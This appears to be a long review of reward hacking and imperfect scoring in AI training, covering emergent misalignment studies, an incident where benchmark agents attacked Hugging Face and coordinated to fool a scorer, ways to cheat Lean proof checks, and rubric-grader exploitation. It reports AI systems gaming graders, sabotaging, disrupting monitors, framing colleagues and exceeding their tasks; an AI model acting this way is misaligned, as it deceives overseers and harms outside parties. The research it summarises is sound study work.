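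Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations sampled from its internal coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns sampled from ChatGPT. These counts miss anything a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues report results from an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled attempts, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. But a model can have information about a grader without acting on it, so the 5 per cent is not a rate of reward-seeking.

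### From cheating to other misconduct

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to those tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those other ways.

Anthropic's team started with a model trained only to predict text. The team told the model about several ways to cheat, either in invented documents or in the prompt, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the models also committed sabotage and cooperated with people with malicious aims. The documents alone had no such effect, so the team attributed the misconduct to the cheating.

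The tasks were real, but the researchers had planted the knowledge of how to cheat, and the resulting models were experimental. The paper therefore shows that training on a flawed score can have this effect, not that it did so in any Claude model Anthropic released. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because they don't have Claude's parameters or Anthropic's training tasks.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, came as close as they could with open models and programming-contest problems. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, which could cheat in three ways, for instance by redefining "equal". When the information about cheating came only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved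 afterwards.

| Model | Average over all misconduct tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, and two runs of the same model could differ greatly. For comparison, the team trained other copies the same way but with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison copy. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison copy had also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

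In Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, the invented documents raised the misconduct score before reinforcement learning began, so some of the misconduct may come from training on documents about AI systems that cheat rather than from cheating. Anthropic had not seen this early rise in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter grader than Anthropic's, because the original had counted some gibberish and confusion from small models as misconduct. This makes their rates hard to compare with Anthropic's.

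OpenAI tried some of Anthropic's misconduct tests on the o3 training run and found no misconduct. This is weak evidence about whether cheating generalises to misconduct, because the model had rarely managed to cheat during that part of its training. Its preference for the grader still grew during the run, so a developer who counts only successful cheats could miss this change.

The case that cheating makes models more responsive to graders is stronger than the case that it makes them malicious. Anthropic's result may well be right for its own models and training tasks, but the effect seems to depend on details that nobody has identified yet.

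### Telling the model that it may cheat

Anthropic also tested inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is permitted. When training rewards a shortcut that the instructions forbid, it reinforces disobedience along with the shortcut. Permitting the shortcut avoids this. Anthropic reported that the models kept cheating, but that the cheating spread less to other kinds of misconduct.

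The British replication gives this less support. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, from one that asked it to cheat to one that told it not to. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But it framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with the prompts that permitted cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict. The comparison is weak evidence because it used one small model with one run per prompt, and the team later found that its training settings had probably kept misconduct low. Højmark and colleagues describe permitting cheating as a partial remedy. They cite a 2026 paper whose title includes the claim that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers", which means a model might behave well in most situations and badly in those that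 resemble its training.

Permission prompts are compatible with the advice to give coding models strict instructions, which greatly reduced cheating on short puzzles. Those instructions were given to finished models, while permission is given during training and the developer can remove it afterwards. The trained model may still cheat, and a customer whose program doesn't work gains little from the model's good behavior elsewhere. Permission is therefore most useful as insurance against faulty tests that the developer hasn't found. When the developer knows a test is faulty, repairing it addresses both the cheating and the wider misbehavior.

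### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the researchers found, including findings about the agents' motives that are relevant to reward-seeking.

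Each task required the agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to fool that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

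Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) says this was the most common motive in the agents' reasoning. Other agents wanted the solution to a particular task, or passwords and computing resources that the group could use.

These agents kept going after they had the flag, acting on a false belief about what the grader would reward. A model that had only learned a local trick would presumably have stopped there. The behavior fits reward-seeking well, though that isn't the only explanation.

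According to the newsletter EHO Musings, METR concluded that at least 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete using the required flaw. The newsletter argues that the agents had a clear definition of success but no acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating on impossible coding problems once it could hand them to a person. Perhaps these agents would also have stopped if they had been able to report that a task was broken. The lack of such an option might explain why they started cheating, but it doesn't explain why they put so much effort into the scorer.

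Imitation may explain why so many joined in. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged the attack was outside the assignment but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If many agents reasoned like this, their participation is much weaker evidence about motive than 700 separate decisions would be.

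Some agents also risked failing their own task to help the others learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that unless it had already given up on the score. One agent that Axios quotes had more or less given up, reasoning that its own "utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which had first proposed a risky experiment on the scorer, cancelled its own attempt because it might spoil its submission. The agents probably had mixed motives, and the mix may have differed between agents.

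One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A less persistent model with the same motive might have given up after an hour.

These findings rest on what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused their behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and relied on AI systems, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of them. They looked only at agents that had joined the message exchange, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so they can't say how common the motive was among the rest. Most of the activity came from an internal model, which OpenAI traces to training runs for research models it did not intend to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

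An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give isolated agents tasks known to be solvable, then use invented documents to convince half of them that the scorer reads their records and the other half that it checks only the flag. If the agents who believed that only the flag mattered submitted it and stopped, while the others kept trying to fool the scorer, neither imitation nor impossible tasks could explain the difference.

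## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Unlike a test suite, a mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check it step by step if someone writes it in a suitable language. Developers can therefore reward an AI system for its proofs with very little risk of rewarding a wrong one. The proxy is closer to the target here than in any of the other examples. But a correct proof may prove a different statement from the one people had in mind, or one that few people care about.

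### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Most of the work described below uses one called Lean, along with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems written by Lean's users.

Suppose a Lean user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She writes that if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then there is a whole number k with a + b = 2k. Lean displays the last part as the goal. She proposes k = m + n, and the goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). She cites a rule of arithmetic from the library that proves this equation, which leaves no goals and completes the proof. If she had proposed k = m + n + 1, Lean would have rejected the last step.

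Long proofs have many such steps, and users leave the routine ones to helper programs called tactics. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because the tactic must write out every elementary step, and a separate program, the kernel, checks them all against Lean's basic rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the tactics or the author of the proof.

An AI system might still get around the kernel, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several ways it could cheat. A submission could assume the result as a new axiom, or use `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step. It could also redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom block all of these with a checker called Comparator. It compares the statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms,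 and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The same precautions work for every problem, whereas a coding benchmark needs sound new tests for each task.

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment Comparator runs in. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that false acceptances should be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. A pass is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the statement, as written, has been proved.

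A failed check is much less informative, because a model can have a correct argument and be unable to formalise it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Its proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. People had to check the original proof first, and Xena (2026) recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that OpenAI announced it with statements from mathematicians who had checked it.

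### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof using feedback from Lean. The company modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The current goal is like a position on the board, and a tactic is like a move. Lean applies the tactic and returns either the new goals or an error. The proof is complete when no goals remain, and training makes AlphaProof more likely to choose the tactics that led to complete proofs. Unlike a reward model, Lean's kernel is as reliable on unusual proofs as on ordinary ones.

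Few mathematical problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind used software to translate more into it. According to Nature Asia, this produced 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were surely wrong, but the system could still practise valid reasoning on them, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement and a proof of it is still correct. A faulty test, by contrast, can reward a coding model for incorrect code.

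AlphaProof would learn nothing from a problem it never solves, so it generates many variants of each of the hardest problems and trains on those. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Their score was equivalent to a silver medal.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for mathematical objects that a program can score, rather than writing proofs. A language model receives the code of some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes. An evaluator runs each new program and scores the object it produces, and the best programs become examples for later rounds. The language model's parameters don't change, so the score is used to select programs instead of training the model.

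One of its problems asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the balls become coins, the answer is six. If each coin has a radius of 1, the centres of the outer coins are 2 from the centre of the middle coin and must be at least 2 from each other. Six evenly spaced coins have neighbouring centres exactly 2 apart. With seven evenly spaced coins, that distance falls to 1.74, so they overlap. The smallest distance between the centres could serve as a score, which could also be used to compare how close failed arrangements come to working.

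The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, and the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can verify this arrangement almost at once by checking the distance between each of the 175,528 pairs of centres. The check proves that 593 balls fit but doesn't rule out 594.

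Most open problems require a proof of a general statement rather than an object of this kind, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, so there is nothing to score numerically. Even when there is an object to check, the checking program can be faulty. One benchmark accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to many digits, so it needs a language model to reject formulas that simply contain the number. Two problems were removed from another benchmark in July 2026 because their checkers would not have reliably recognised correct solutions.

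### FrontierMath and its answer key

Many of the best-known mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, not the reasoning. One is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, whose problems are original and unpublished. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. The model submits an answer of a specified type, such as a number, and a program compares it with the recorded answer. This is much easier than checking a proof, but a model can get the right answer from a bad argument, and the recorded answer may be wrong.

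When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which raises the question of whether its models were exposed to the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25 per cent) and three of the other 28 (11 per cent). The higher rate on the withheld problems is reassuring about GPT-5 Pro, but it doesn't settle the question for later models.

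The two Tier 4 scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch changed the problems in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 42 per cent after human review. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If right answers would have been marked wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on the original set.

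Experts had written and vetted these problems, so the errors show how hard it is to write a reliable answer key at this level. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of the models broadly the same.

### Open problems with a formal check

Lean can check a proof without an answer key, so models can be tested on problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for a new Epoch benchmark of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours.

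GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 per cent), at a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts but two others in only one of three, so results from a single attempt understate what the model can do.

One of the five is from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

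The same model scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and 3 per cent on these problems in the same month. Bloom's problems are harder, since mathematicians have failed to solve them, and a model also has to formalise its argument. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, because of the need to formalise, the score may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

The 3 per cent figure soon looked out of date as a measure of what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions from any source, showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

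### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers.

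Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest are ordinary written proofs that somebody has to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Lean catches this kind of error automatically.

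Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have reviewed the whole collection.

Such a review of 722 manuscripts would take about 555 expert referees, at the rate of the second round of First Proof, which needed thirty for 39 submissions. First Proof is a contest in which AI systems write ordinary proofs for research problems. Lean could save most of that work for formalised results, but people would still need to read the formal statements.

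### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel can't tell whether a formal statement says what a mathematician meant. Erdős problem 124 is a well-documented example. Choose some whole numbers of at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each, starting from 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once, whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each chosen number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

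This version has a short proof. Merge the lists in order of size to get 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A known result called Brown's criterion says that if such a sequence starts with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Take any entry t. The powers of d below t add up to at least (t − 1)/(d − 1), so all the entries below t add up to at least

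(t − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1)) ≥ t − 1,

which is what the criterion requires.

Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question in 1996, with lists that start later, for instance at 3, 4 and 7. Without the 1s, each list's sum falls short by 1 and the argument breaks down. In 1997 Erdős restated the problem in two collections but left out the condition that the lists start later. Bloom's website listed this easier version as open, and in November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that nobody had noticed the missing condition until then. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions as separate formal statements.

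In this case the formal statement matched one that Erdős had published, and the mistake was probably his. The translation into Lean can also introduce mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected a formal version of Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic that roughly rules out certain in-between sizes of infinity, because that version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, the assumption that no such sizes exist.

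Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give an idea of how common the problem is. They ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems marked as open, and its own checker, which reads ordinary prose, passed 212 answers. People could definitely grade 200 of these:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
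| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Lean could have separated the 137 from the rest, but not the 50 from the 13. The 50 are so numerous partly because a misstated problem is often easier than the intended one, so a system that tries every problem on a list will solve a disproportionate number of misstated ones. Many of the 50 also arose because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told the system which one Bloom's website uses.

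The remedy is for an expert to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Bloom did this for the 18 AI-formalised statements in Epoch's benchmark. But he knows these problems unusually well, and even an accurate formalisation can repeat a mistake the problem's author made.

### Importance, explanation and choice of problem

Proving the intended statement doesn't make the result new or important. Of the 13 meaningful answers that Feng and colleagues found, 8 already had solutions in the literature. They judged that none of the other 5 would be worth a research paper on its own, and they spent more effort searching the literature than checking the proofs.

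In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, mathematicians disagreed about how much problem 124 mattered. Bloom compared it to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. Kevin Buzzard, before he knew how easy it was, thought that solving even a neglected Erdős problem mattered more than solving a random question from an obscure paper. He also doubted that many interesting problems have very short solutions. James Hanson objected that no theorem rules out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

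Epoch AI has tried to grade importance for another of its benchmarks, a set of open problems whose solutions a program can check. An editorial board sorts the problems into four tiers. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, for a problem to be in the lowest tier, someone must have posed it at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Problem 124 would meet the age requirement, though perhaps not the one for teams. The criteria are also proxies for importance, and using them to reward AI would favour well-known questions over new ones that might turn out to matter more.

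Explanation is just as hard to score. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better. Formalisation doesn't make a proof clearer. When Bloom studied Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture, he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, but Lean would score both versions the same.

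Choosing the problem may be the hardest part of the work to automate. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own research, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Timothy Chow argued in the discussion about problem 124 that computers will need to form conjectures whose solutions give mathematicians useful tools for other problems. He thought setting AI such a challenge would be difficult, though maybe not impossible.

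Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions it answered. Those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the day of the release the start of a new era for mathematics, while the Association for Human Mathematics called it a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

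## Scoring work that has no answer key

No program can check a doctor's advice or a research paper the way Lean checks a proof, but people do grade such work. Teachers often mark essays with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. AI developers now use rubrics in training. Experts write the criteria, a language model grades each answer against them, and the weighted total is the reward. If this works, the principle extends far beyond maths and code, because someone can write a rubric for almost any task.

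So far it works in part. Models trained on rubrics meet more of the criteria, but in some experiments their answers got worse.

### A rubric with four criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer as

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the weights,

where the verdict on a criterion is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Training on right and wrong answers is then the special case of a rubric with one criterion. A reward model trained on people's comparisons gives only a number, whereas a rubric also shows which criteria earned the points.

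Suppose a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. At that age a fever can mean a serious infection, so a doctor should see the baby urgently. Here is an invented rubric with two possible answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take the baby to a doctor at once | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to check the temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
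| Advises on feeding | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises on clothing and the room | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 5/11 = 0.45 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

The long answer scores higher, although it leaves out the one piece of advice that matters. If the model had made only these two attempts, training would make the long answer more likely. The expert could raise the first criterion's weight to 7, so that the short answer would win 7 to 6. But with one more two-point criterion, say on sleep, a slightly longer answer would win again. Real rubrics often have many more minor criteria than this one.

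### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI's HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to build it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 scoring criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another, and that the weights are not tied to the strength of the medical evidence.

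The grader is GPT-4.1, a language model. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A perfect grader would get 1, and one that always answered "met" would get less than 0.5. GPT-4.1 got 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 graded responses and got 0.707.

Whether 0.71 is good enough depends on how well physicians agree with each other, and they often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left about 82 per cent of the variation in their verdicts unexplained. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, therefore had two separate groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions, and uses their agreement as a realistic standard for its automatic grader. That standard is fair, but a physician might be wrong, so matching one is a lower standard than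 passing a sound test suite.

Another OpenAI benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), goes well beyond medicine, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the main score, other experts in the same occupation rank two or more pieces of work, without a rubric and without being told who made them. In 2025 they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

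Each comparison took the experts over an hour, which is far too slow for training. OpenAI therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The gap is small, but the experts themselves often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders and don't consider the automatic one a full substitute.

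Agreement figures can also make a grader look better than it is. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executives' decisions, an AI grader's scores correlated more closely with people's scores than people's scores did with each other. But the grader rated the best models too high and the worst too low, which strengthened the correlation by exaggerating the differences between models.

GDPval leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people, and its instructions spell out the whole task. In real jobs, people often have to figure out what the task is, and the models did worse when they got less context.

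### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to know whether rubrics could be used to train a model, not just to test it. Experts' rubrics were scarce, so they mostly had language models write the criteria from reference answers. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 attempts at each question. For one comparison, they trained on part of HealthBench, where physicians' rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 other conversations.

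| What the model was trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of ten, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics worked much better than imitation, and rubrics written by models worked about as well as those written by physicians, provided the models had a good answer to work from. So experts may not need to write every criterion, but someone still has to supply the good answers.

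In these rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This worked better than adding up points, which Gunjal and colleagues call "brittle". In a separate test, they found that removing the labels that marked some criteria as essential made little difference (38.8 per cent without them and 37.2 per cent with them).

HealthBench uses rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has practised for that kind of test. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also graded answers in both training and the test. The gain on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was smaller but is better evidence that the model learned something more general. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on marks given without a rubric.

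### Higher scores, worse answers

The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained copies of a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three leading models from different companies re-grade the answers.

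At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of these credits that all three other graders rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. The weak grader gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, for claims the answer never made, or for merely mentioning the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

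A better grader therefore helps a lot when criteria are being misapplied, but not when the rubric leaves them out. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, graders who used the rubric preferred its answers, while graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a sharper fall in medicine. After training on a weighted sum, a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek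 care not be buried in text.

Length was a symptom more than a cause, since cutting the answers by 42 per cent didn't restore the lost score. The paper traces much of the problem to the addition of points. Its most telling experiment involved no training at all. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

- Naming a specific extra item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points.
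- Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning moved it by about 1 point.

The reward hardly changed when the main advice was lost. The paper's remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose, in the feverish baby example, that the urgent referral and the feeding advice form a group worth 7 points, and the other two criteria form a group worth 4. The long answer's reward falls from 0.55 to 0.36, because its feeding advice gets no credit without the referral. Adding the referral would then raise its reward by 0.64 instead of 0.45. But the short answer gets no reward, so a badly chosen group can penalize an answer that gets the main point right.

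Grouping the same criteria word for word recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's credit if the answer does something harmful such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria to 36.8. That is well above 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. (The untrained model did well there partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the longer rubric asked for.)

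The damage doesn't occur on every kind of task. For writing, two graders without a rubric preferred the trained model in at least 98 per cent of comparisons. For science, one of them preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of comparisons and the other in 90 per cent, so at least one is unreliable there. AI graders produced all the scores in this paper, including those on the physicians' criteria, so clinicians might judge the answers differently.

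Developers have other partial remedies. They can leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice, or they can repair faulty criteria before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the criteria and lists other approaches. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to tell when to stop training. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this probability stopped improving at about the same point as the answers did, while the training reward kept rising.

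### Why guessing pays

A scoring rule can reward guessing even when every question has a known answer. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but it has no chance of one if it says "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

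They propose charging for mistakes. The question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should say it doesn't know. At 90 per cent it can expect 0.6 points and should answer. Under the usual rule, t is 0 and answering always pays.

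Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric whose wording suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. They would rather change these main benchmarks than add new tests for falsehoods, because developers who want to top the popular rankings would otherwise still prefer a model that guesses. Stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question also matters, because a model can then adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bolder one depends on where the threshold is set.

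SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, is one of the nine, so a model gains nothing on it by admitting that it can't fix a bug. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating on impossible coding problems once it could hand them to a person.

The scheme is easy to apply to a question about a birthday but harder to apply to a long answer that makes twenty claims, some of them trivial. It also treats every mistake as equally bad. The argument is mathematical, and how much the penalty would reduce falsehoods in practice depends on whether models can learn to estimate how likely they are to be right.

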